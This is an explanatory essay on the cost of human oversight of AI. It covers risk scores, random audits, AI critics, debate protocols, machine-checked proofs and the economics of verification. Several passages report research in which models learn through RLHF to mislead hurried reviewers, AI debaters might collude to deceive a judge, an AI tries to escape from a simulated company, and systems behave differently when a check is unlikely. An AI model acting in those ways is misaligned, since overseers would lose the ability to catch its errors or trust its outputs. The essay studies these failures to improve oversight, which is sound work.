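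The trial tested the score and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one Swedish centre. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, found no other randomised evidence of higher detection and concluded that each programme must test the AI on its own patients. At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial. Screening programmes are likely to face pressure to cut further, because examinations scored 1 to 7 made up about three-quarters of the total but included only six of the 244 cancers. At 50 readings an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours on this group for each cancer they found.

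Before a programme stops reading these examinations, it needs to know what the score misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older and a newer version of a commercial system on past screenings. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But it gave that score to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, practically the same as the older version's 45.0%. A claims office could have the same problem if it tests its score only against errors that reviewers have found. The score may appear to improve every year while the errors that everybody misses remain in claims that nobody reads.

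Scores can also go wrong when conditions change. Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past examinations from five services in Britain's National Health Service. But when researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the data differed enough that they had to reset its thresholds, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A wrong threshold sends people too many cases or too few, and only an excess is obvious to them.

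### One remote worker for dozens of driverless cars

Driverless taxi companies apply the same idea while a decision is still in progress. Waymo, the largest US operator and a sister company of Google, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 vehicles, although not all 3,000 would have been on the road at once. The fleet was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if all 70 assistants on duty had always been busy, they could have given each ride less than two minutes of attention on average.

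The car's software requests help from a remote assistant when it meets an ambiguous situation, so the assistants don't have to watch the cars. They respond within seconds on average. Waymo told Congress that the car keeps driving itself and may reject the advice (Business Day, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). The car thus computes its own risk score. This keeps human work to a minimum, but nobody reviews a mistake the car makes in a situation its software didn't flag as ambiguous.

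The Chinese operator Pony.ai went from one remote worker per 20 vehicles to one per 30 within about a year, GMT8 Press' *Pony.ai (PONY.US)* reported. Companies may count staff and vehicles differently, so these ratios are a poor basis for ranking them. Waymo's ratio may also be out of date. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) reported that its fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 by October 2026 and that it planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 people on duty.

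The ratios don't show whether the cars need less help or the staff are busier. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and four other companies refused to say how often remote staff intervene. It also describes a case in which human help made things worse. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, which the car could have rejected.

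A small remote team can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for a person to confirm it was safe to go that a backlog formed and some answers came late. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, quoted Waymo's account and noted that some stranded robotaxis blocked others. If all 3,000 cars sent a request at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait more than 20 minutes.

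When the cars can't reach anyone in time, they usually pull over. That is sensible for one car but works less well when hundreds need to do it on the same streets. To cover such a day, a company would have to pay staff who are idle most of the year, and a rival could save that money without anyone noticing until the next power cut.

The claims office has the same weakness. If a software update makes the AI misread every invoice from one hospital chain, the expected 200 risky claims could become 600 in a morning, and the office would have to choose between letting the queue grow and spending less time on each claim. The risk score may also fail if it uses the same garbled invoices as the AI. Using a second AI to review the claims people don't has a similar limit, because it may miss the same errors as the first.

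### Random audits

In a random audit, a person reviews a randomly chosen share of decisions, whatever their risk score. If people audit a share r of decisions and the AI makes n bad ones, each selected independently, the chance that all of them escape is

(1 − r)^n

A random audit of 5% of decisions has a 7.7% chance of missing all of 50 bad decisions, but a 95% chance of missing a single disastrous one. Audits are therefore useful for catching recurring errors but nearly useless against a rare catastrophe.

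The formula assumes that an auditor recognises every bad decision. If the reviewer catches only 60% of the errors in audited cases, the effective audit rate falls to 3%, and the chance that all 50 errors escape is 22%. The formula also assumes that each claim is selected independently. An office that audited every claim on one randomly chosen day in 20 would still review 5% of its claims, but if all 50 errors fell on the same day, it would have a 95% chance of missing them all. If the office samples claims individually and the errors share a cause, finding one bad decision can lead it to the other 49.

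Random audits cost more than they save by catching errors. Auditing 5% of all claims costs the office $0.15 a claim, averaged over all claims, and saves the firm $0.06. But audits give the firm information it can't get from risk-based review, in which reviewers see only the claims with high risk scores. Suppose the office reviews its riskiest 20% of claims and also audits 5% of the rest. This raises its total cost from $2.14 to $2.25 a claim, still below the $2.50 it would be without any review. At 100,000 claims a year, auditors would read 4,000 low-risk claims and find about 12 errors. Finding 30 would mean the score had become so inaccurate that only half of all errors were still in the riskiest 20%, the point at which risk-based review stops paying for itself.

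Audits can also discourage bad decisions before anyone makes them. Suppose a contractor runs the AI for the insurer and gains G on each claim by cutting a corner, such as using a cheaper model. If an audit exposes this, the contractor pays a penalty F. Cutting the corner doesn't pay if

r × k × F > G

With a 5% audit rate and a 60% catch rate, the penalty must be more than 33 times the gain. A contractor that saves $2 a claim would have to lose more than $67 each time it is caught, whether in fines or lost business. Deterrence also requires the contractor to know about the audits and be able to pay. A penalty doesn't prevent honest errors that the contractor doesn't know how to avoid. It matters for the AI itself only if it changes what the system does, for example because developers use the audit results in further training.

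If the audits deter people from cutting corners, though, they find nothing. A manager under pressure to cut costs will see a bill for auditors with nothing to justify it, much as in Hendrycks's story of firms that remove oversight after months without a correction. Once the audits stop, the incentive to cut corners returns. A contract or rule that fixes the audit rate in advance avoids this, because the manager can't reconsider the rate every quarter.

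Audits also lose their value if the system behaves differently when a check is unlikely. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly during it, while some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. An AI can develop a similar pattern without anyone intending it. If reviewers' corrections shape its training, and they review only large claims, it gets plenty of practice handling large claims carefully but little feedback on small ones. The office can reduce the problem by drawing its sample after each decision is final, using a source of randomness the AI can't access. Risk-based review is easier to game, because a fraudster who discovers that claims over $1,000 go to a person can submit two for $600.

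### Acting first and reviewing later

When a decision must be made too quickly for review beforehand, people can sometimes review it after it takes effect. This works best with an undo window, a period in which someone can still easily reverse the decision. The claims office might tell claimants its decision at once but send payments overnight, which gives reviewers the rest of the day to stop a wrong payment. The cost of the check then no longer includes delay, and reviewers can work through the queue at a steady pace instead of sitting idle part of the time to keep it short.

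But the check may save less. If reviewers can undo only 70% of the loss from an error they find later, reviewing the riskiest fifth of claims saves the firm $0.67 a claim instead of $0.96. That still covers the $0.60 cost, but it wouldn't if reviewers could undo less than about 63% of the loss.

A spending limit caps how much the AI can commit before a person looks. An office that normally pays out $160,000 a day could have its software stop at $200,000 until a manager approves more. A fault would then cost at most $200,000 in a day, however many claims it affected, and on a normal day the limit would take almost no staff time. Trading firms' preset limits work the same way if they are connected to a system that can block orders.

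Staged release applies the idea to changes in the AI itself. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 2% to 20% in an office that handles 400 claims a day. If the office switches every claim to the new version, it will make 400 errors in five working days. If the office starts with 5% of claims and has people review all of them, the new version will make about 20 errors in that time. Reviewers would find about 12 of them, compared with the one or two they would expect to find at the old error rate, and the five days of review would cost $300.

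These methods fail when nobody can undo the AI's action. An agent may delete files that have no backup or send confidential data to a stranger, and a self-driving car may hit someone. Reviewing such decisions afterward can't reverse the damage, so a person has to review them beforehand or the firm has to forbid the AI to make them. Small steps can also add up to something irreversible. A limit of $500 per payment does little if the AI makes 1,000 payments, so the claims office also needs a limit on the daily total.

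A decision can be reversible for the organization that makes it but not for the person it affects. An insurer can reverse a refusal at any time, so it may class refusals as low-risk, but by then the patient may have cancelled the treatment. An undo window helps such patients only if someone reviews refusals before the window closes, without waiting for a complaint.

### Reviewers left with only the hard cases

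Filtering makes a reviewer's work less monotonous. In the claims office, the reviewer now comes across an AI error about every 50 minutes instead of every three and a half hours, which should make it easier to stay alert.

But the remaining claims are probably harder. The figure of $0.60 a claim assumes that a risky claim takes the same four minutes as an average one. If it takes six, the review costs $0.90 and the firm's gain shrinks from $0.36 a claim to $0.06. If it takes more than 6.4 minutes, the firm is better off without the check. If the review still takes four minutes but catches fewer errors, the check loses money once the catch rate falls below 37.5%. A firm that tests its reviewers on ordinary claims and then gives them only difficult ones won't know whether they have become slower or less accurate.

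Easy cases also give reviewers practice and a sense of what a normal case looks like. In the Swedish trial, 12 of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 cases a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone with the AI. A screening programme that removes almost half of the readings leaves fewer for trainees to learn from. Trainees could still read some low-risk examinations, and these readings could also serve as random audits, although trainees will miss more than experienced radiologists would.

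## Making each review faster

Reviewing only the riskiest fifth of claims makes the office cheaper to run than a rival with no reviewers, but each review still takes four minutes. If reviewers could finish in two minutes and still catch 60% of the errors, the office's total cost would fall from $2.14 to $1.84 a claim. The office could also save money by reviewing more claims, because a review would break even at a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%. Reviewers who hurry catch fewer errors, so the office has to save time by giving them less to read, look up or work out.

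### When checking is easier than doing

Most of these methods rely on the idea that checking work takes less effort than producing it. In the board game Go, for example, no human player could tell the self-taught program AlphaZero which move to make next, but anyone who knows the rules can see who has won. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) say in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this easy check made it possible to train the program beyond human ability.

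A long legal contract is harder to review than a game of Go. In Go, the final position shows who played better, so nobody has to check each move. A contract has no final score, and a bad clause can go unnoticed for years. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, and whether a clause is right depends on how a court would read it. A lawyer therefore has to read every clause and imagine the disputes it might cause, which can take nearly as long as drafting the contract.

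Reviewing an insurance claim is more like reviewing the contract. The reviewer goes through the same photographs, invoices and policy as the AI did, so they save only the time needed to write up the decision.

### AI critics

A critic is an AI model that reads another model's output and lists what seems wrong with it. The reviewer can then judge a few specific complaints instead of searching the whole output for mistakes.

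In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT from the GPT-4 family of models. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so that the errors were known in advance. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python then reviewed code without help. They took about 50 minutes per example, which would cost $37.50 at the claims office's rate, and caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the critic did.

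Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone. They often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false complaints. The critics that found the most real bugs also reported the most false ones, and each false bug wastes time or leads someone to wrongly reverse a decision.

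McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its comments agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without the critic, second reviewers marked down 6% of answers rated flawless. The two groups of answers aren't quite comparable, since the first includes only those in which the critic reported a problem.

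These experiments are now two years old and used short pieces of code. They support the claim that critics raise the catch rate, but McAleese and colleagues didn't report whether critics saved time. A firm might use a higher catch rate to justify shorter reviews, but it would have to test whether the catch rate stays higher when reviewers have less time.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

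The benefit of AI help to a reviewer seems to depend on what the AI shows. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater with a search engine got 87.7% right, against 80.6% for the majority vote of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it got 60.5% right and people got 71.3%. Handing only those sentences to people raised the overall score to 89.3%.

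Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters nine kinds of help with the hard sentences. Accuracy clearly improved only when raters saw the search results and quotations the AI had collected, without its reasoning or verdict. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw the verdict together with the AI's reasoning or confidence followed it too often, a pattern known as automation bias. With evidence-only help, the combined score rose to 91.3%.

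The improvement took about 110 hours of human work, because about six people rated each of the 280 sentences at roughly four minutes a rating. They got about 70 more sentences right than the AI alone, so each additional correct sentence took more than an hour and a half. Jain and colleagues didn't compare speed with and without help on the same sentences, so their results don't show whether the evidence saved time.

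The evidence also stopped helping as raters gained practice. By a later round, unassisted raters' average accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing raters the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A tool that speeds up new reviewers could therefore reduce the accuracy of experienced ones.

A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), gave more discouraging results. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting an AI agent's unsafe plan or a model's lie. The researchers chose tasks that the AI models they screened often got wrong, to leave room for people to help. Committees of three people got 62.5% of the questions right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. Because they made different mistakes, someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78.0%.

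Two kinds of AI help were associated with raters doing worse on the questions that the AI got wrong. When raters saw three possible answers from the AI, each with a short reason, committees were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without the help. When the AI split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about, committees were right on 21.8% of the questions that Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2% without the help. Overall accuracy barely changed, because raters with help did better on the questions that the AI got right, so a firm that measured only overall accuracy would have missed the loss. The comparisons are observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference.

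Suppose an assistant halves the review time in the claims office but cuts the catch rate from 60% to 34%, the same proportional drop that the three possible answers caused. The office still reviews the riskiest fifth of its claims.

| Review of the riskiest 20% | Errors caught, out of 20 | Firm's total cost per claim | Society's gain per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four minutes, no assistant | 9.6 | $2.14 | +$3.24 |
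| Two minutes, same catch rate | 9.6 | $1.84 | +$3.54 |
| Two minutes, catch rate 34% | 5.4 | $2.26 | +$1.86 |

An assistant that lowers the catch rate this much leaves the firm worse off than it would be without one, but a manager who tracked only minutes per claim would count the assistant as a success.

### Debate before a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that a person who couldn't answer the question alone could still tell which side won the argument.

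*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One AI writes the code, and another claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function step by step. The second objects to a step that relies on a software library, saying the library's documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge only has to check which version is installed, without reading the rest of the code.

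Computer scientists already knew ways for a weak checker to verify the work of a much more powerful computer. Those methods need exactly defined tasks, and their main theorems fail when the answer depends on human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras showed that competition between two AIs can let a weak checker verify work in those cases too.

In the simplest version of debate, AI system A writes out every step of its work. Its opponent, B, points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If 1,000 steps contain one error, a judge who checks a step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it, but B can go straight to it. For work of T steps, the AIs' effort grows in proportion to T·log T, only slightly faster than the work itself. The human judge answers the same number of questions however large T is.

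People don't always agree, so in a second version, A predicts how they will judge each step. Suppose A is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study for a clear flaw and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree. If B objects, human raters look at that study, and A wins if the share who agree with the exclusion is close enough to three-quarters.

The number of ratings in this version grows with K², where K limits how much small shifts in human judgements can change the final answer. If every judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" can shift by at most K points. If K stays fixed as the work gets longer, the number of ratings does too. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to T, and this version no longer saves any ratings.

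The theorem shows that the human work stops growing, but not that it is affordable. With K equal to 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it must estimate very precisely how many people agree. A practical version would probably have a weaker guarantee and need far fewer ratings.

The result also assumes that a person with unlimited time could check A's work from what A has written down, and that both AIs predict human judgements accurately. The theorem treats human judgement as the standard of truth, so if most people are wrong about a step, the debate will be wrong too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open how to handle judges who reliably err on some questions.

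In the debate proposal, human judges also work only during training. Once the system is in use, people accept debater A's output unless debater B objects, and nobody reviews individual cases. A firm could send disputed steps to a person, but the proposal doesn't include this. Debate as proposed makes training cheaper to supervise but doesn't by itself keep a person in the loop.

Jain and colleagues included a basic form of debate in their fact-checking experiment, with one AI write-up arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. Raters did no better than they did without help. But the write-ups didn't respond to each other, so the debate couldn't narrow to a single step, which the theory relies on.

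### Arguments too hard for the honest side

Debate fails if the honest AI can't find the flaw in its opponent's argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described one way this can happen, the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in experiments with debate. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many difficult smaller claims, at least one of them false. The honest debater may know that something is wrong but be unable to say where, so the judge has no specific claim to check.

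The 2023 protocol avoids this by making A write out its whole argument in a form a person could follow. For code, A must document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. That is a lot of extra work for the AI, and some correct answers may have no such explanation.

In the 2025 protocol, one AI, Alice the prover, divides the problem into smaller claims, and another, Bob the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice must then choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that neither AI can find it, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show which one is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average with about as much computation as a dishonest Alice uses.

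However, an honest Alice can also lose if her argument is unstable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts would change its conclusion. If her conclusion depends on 100 independent claims that are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is only 37%. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even if they are correct. A firm would then have to send some good work to a person or redo it, which uses up part of the time saved.

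The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent and studies how a single AI could prove its work to a checker with access to human judgement. These results are all theorems about idealised debaters, and it is uncertain how closely trained models would follow them.

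### Overseers weaker than the system they oversee

Critics and judges may also have to check systems more capable than themselves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by having language models play four games in which a "guard" tried to stop or expose an opponent. The guard had to find hidden malicious code, judge a debate, identify the killer in the party game Mafia, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company.

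They scored the models with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If the guard's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A guard rated equal to its opponent wins half the time. A guard rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, one rated 400 points lower wins 9%, and one rated 800 points lower wins 1%.

In debate, judges with greater general ability earned higher ratings, but debaters gained almost nothing from it. In the hidden-code game, attackers' ratings rose faster with general ability than guards' ratings did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote malicious code that worked.

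Engels and colleagues then modelled a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every link must hold, so the chain's chance of working is the product of the chances at each link, or 66% for four links that each hold 90% of the time. Even with the best number of links, they estimated the following chances of overseeing a system 400 points stronger in general ability.

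| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap grows. The debate result is also weaker than it looks, because a judge picking a side at random is right half the time.

The percentages are a poor forecast for human reviewers because all the guards were AI models, the deception was role-play, and the malicious code was often obvious to people. But AI systems keep improving while people's abilities change little, so the gap will widen without better tools. In the claims office, a check with a 10% catch rate would save the firm $0.20 on an average claim, enough to pay for 16 seconds of a reviewer's time.

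### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

In mathematics and some software, a person can skip almost the whole review. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It makes sure that each step follows by the rules of logic from a short list of basic assumptions and results it has already checked. It rejects any proof with a gap, no matter how famous or persuasive the author is, and a person has no more to read for a thousand-page proof than for a one-page proof.

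Lean can check a proof, but it can't tell whether the statement being proved means what its author intended. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that statement, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A person must still read the statement (called a specification when it describes software), the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions.

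Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras ran into a mild form of this problem. They used Lean to check their theorem on debates with varying human judgements, but the Lean version differs from the printed protocol in a few details, including its constants. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants, and the printed ones have not been checked in Lean.

A much larger example came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that they cover 372 families of related results and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Nearly all came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.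 Experts usually need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

About 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, that leaves about 216 without one. Even if each took one expert only a month to check, checking them all would take 18 years of work. OpenAI says some results without Lean versions could contain mistakes, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The day after the release, the company revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error in a proof, a kind of mistake Lean is very good at catching.

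For the results with Lean versions, mathematicians can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. This is easiest for famous problems, whose wording experts have agreed on for decades. For a new result, the AI may have written the claim, the proof and the formal statement, and a person has to check that they match. Lean also can't show whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science noted.

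### Checkers with the same blind spots

A firm that can't afford a person as the critic might use a second AI. If each checker misses 40% of errors independently, the two together miss 16%, or about three of the claims office's 20 errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, they still miss eight, and the second checker adds cost without catching any more errors.

Studies suggest that real systems fall between these cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to give the same wrong answers, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

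Using an AI checker from another company may not prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as closely correlated between AI judges from different providers as between those from the same provider. Using a different type of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge, though some of those "errors" may be cases on which human raters disagreed.

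People's mistakes are less like an AI's than another AI's mistakes are. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two AI models. This is a good reason to pay for a human reviewer even when another AI is more accurate on average. But the AI help they tested made people's errors more like the AI's, so a badly designed assistant can remove the difference the firm is paying for.

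### Answers that persuade without being right

Developers often train models to produce answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If reviewers can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, this can teach a model to make its mistakes more convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models and reviewers who had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text or ten minutes to judge a program. Before the models were trained, reviewers caught 59% of the wrong answers about texts, almost the same as the claims reviewer's catch rate. After one version of the training, they caught 35%. The share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18.3 percentage points. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy on either task.

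The trained models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write programs harder to read. Their programs also passed the simple tests reviewers tended to write, even when they failed harder ones. Wen and colleagues trained the programming model to pass the two simplest tests, to imitate what hurried reviewers check. The models were small even for 2024, and the effect may be much larger or smaller in current systems.

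Still, Mitchell and colleagues warn about training on tired supervisors' approvals, and the experiment suggests that their warning also applies to reviewers who are only short of time, such as those in an office that has cut its reviews to two minutes. It applies to critic models too, since OpenAI trained CriticGPT on contractors' ratings of its comments. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may also introduce new biases.

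Debate might reduce the danger, because an opponent can rebut a persuasive falsehood. Engels and colleagues found that stronger debaters gained little, which supports this, at least for AI judges in short debates. They also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, in which case neither would rebut the other's falsehoods.

### Goals nobody can write down

Lean works only when somebody can state the goal exactly. Parts of an insurance claim meet that condition. Software can check whether the policy was in force on the day of the accident, whether the invoice adds up and whether the payment is below the limit. But it takes judgement to decide whether damage was "sudden" or "gradual", whether a customer took reasonable care and whether a refusal is fair.

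Leaving the exact parts of each review to software could make the rest affordable. If software did two and a half of the reviewer's four minutes of work, the remaining minute and a half would cost $1.13. That is just under the $1.20 break-even cost, so the office would gain by having a person check every claim, provided the catch rate stayed at 60%.

But the software would also correct some of the errors that made human review worth paying for. If it removed a quarter of them, the AI's error rate would fall from 2% to 1.5% and the break-even cost would fall to $0.90, so the reviewer would have to finish in 1.2 minutes. The remaining errors would be the ones that take judgement to find.

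## Why a human step may be priced out even when it is cheap

People who hold the rival view expect every way of making checks cheaper to end like that last example, with errors so rare that the human part must get cheaper again. They can accept that risk scores, AI critics and machine-checked proofs all cut the cost of a check. But they argue that AI will keep getting faster, cheaper and more accurate while people read and think at much the same speed, so every human step will eventually be too slow, too expensive or worse than the system it checks.

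### A fixed half hour

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, including half an hour for a final check. If AI does the other nine and a half hours of work 100 times faster, it finishes in 5.7 minutes. With a person still doing the check, the job now takes about 36 minutes, and the check takes up 84% of that time instead of 5%. Even if the AI finished its part instantly, the job would still take half an hour, so the total speedup can't exceed 20-fold. This is known as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that can't be split among processors limits how much adding processors can speed it up.

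| AI's speed on its part of the job | Time with the check | Time without the check | The check's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 87 minutes | 57 minutes | 34% |
| 100 times faster | 36 minutes | 5.7 minutes | 84% |
| 1,000 times faster | 31 minutes | 34 seconds | 98% |

A firm that keeps the check takes one and a half times as long as its rival in the first row and 54 times as long in the last, although the check is the same in both.

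The same limit applies to the amount of work a firm can do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that a person who can easily judge one agent's output can't do so for a hundred agents working at once. If faster AI increases demand for the ten-hour job 100-fold, the checks alone will take five times as many hours as all the work did before. The firm must then hire many more reviewers or spend less human time on each job. If its output keeps growing faster than its staff, the human time per job must keep falling.

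This is a strong argument against any check that takes a fixed time on every job. But if a person checks only one job in 20, the check takes an average of 1.5 minutes per job and the maximum gain rises to 400-fold. If the firm can reverse a result after sending it, the check can happen afterwards and doesn't delay the customer. In many businesses, another step takes longer than the check. A claimant who takes three days to send photographs of a flooded kitchen won't notice a half-hour review, so an insurer that drops the review gains no speed that a customer would pay for.

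If output grows by half each year and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share of work they can review falls by a third each year. After ten years, a firm that began by checking everything would be checking 1.7%. People would still be involved, but the value of their review would depend almost entirely on how well the firm chose which jobs to check.

Catalini and colleagues call verification the "ultimate weak link" in an automated economy, because even if AI did 99% of the work, the human 1% would hold back the rest. The price of a scarce input usually rises when production can't go on without it, so reviewers would benefit if firms couldn't skip the check. But while a firm can't sell a car without wheels, it can send out a claim decision that nobody has checked. The human step therefore limits output only for firms that insist on it, and they compete with firms that don't.

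### Catalini, Hui and Wu on the cost of verifying

Catalini and colleagues, who are economists, build their theory on two costs. The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. They describe the cost of having a person verify the result as

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

It takes milliseconds to find out that a program won't compile, and years to find out whether an investment in a start-up was a good one. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost because somebody is responsible for the outcome in the meantime. Experience reduces this cost, because an expert can often judge the outcome without waiting for it.

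A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a person's wage, and verifies the result when checking it costs less than the budget the firm has set for verification. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does it more cheaply than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| AI doesn't do it more cheaply | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

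Checking that an invoice adds up belongs in the safe industrial zone. A company strategy written by AI, whose faults may take five years to appear, belongs in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. They expect it to widen, because more computing power makes more tasks cheap for AI to do but doesn't make any of them affordable to verify.

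Imagine an economy with 100 kinds of task, of which people can afford to verify 50. AI can do 30 kinds cheaply, including 25 of those 50, so it does five kinds unchecked. Later AI can do 90 kinds, including 46 of the 50, so it does 44 kinds unchecked, even though people can still afford to verify the same 50.

Firms use AI in the runaway risk zone for the same reason that the claims office drops its reviewers. In the theory, a firm sets its verification budget to minimise what it spends on verification plus what it expects to pay for unverified failures. If nobody makes it pay for those failures, the best budget is the smallest possible. Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Trojan Horse" externality, meaning work that passes its tests and meets its targets but doesn't do what people wanted. They calculate its size by multiplying the amount of AI work by the share that nobody verifies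 and the share that has strayed from what people intended. If a firm runs 1,000 jobs, leaves 60% unverified, and 10% of those stray, it has 60 bad jobs and doesn't know which they are. Firms also underinvest in verification because the tools and lessons it produces help their rivals too.

The theory adds two reasons why human checking could get more expensive over time. One is that people become experts by doing routine work, which AI is taking over. In the simplest version, expertise eventually becomes proportional to the time people spend practicing. If routine work halves and nothing replaces it, expertise halves and verifying a task costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and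 Chen put the gap at 19% for the most exposed jobs. The gap is consistent with firms training fewer future reviewers, though it doesn't show that reviewers have become worse.

The other reason is that experts create training data whenever they check something, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". A claims reviewer's corrections help train the next version of the AI to handle the claims that used to need a reviewer. An expert who refused to take part would gain little, because others with similar knowledge would accept the pay.

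### How much the theory can carry

Catalini and colleagues don't calibrate their model or estimate how many tasks are in each zone, how quickly expertise fades or how fast the gap is growing. They leave a full formal treatment of several extensions to a later version. The widening gap also follows from their assumptions, because in the core equations the cost of automating every task falls towards zero as computing power grows, while human experience limits verification. The equations are therefore not evidence that AI will become cheap at every task, or that checking can't improve at a similar pace.

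Whether losing experts makes verification more or less expensive depends on an assumption about pay. In the core model, losing them makes verification more expensive. In an extension, experts' wages rise faster than their skill, so the formula implies that more experienced people cost more per task verified and that losing them would make verification cheaper by that measure. Which version fits depends on real wages, which the paper doesn't estimate.

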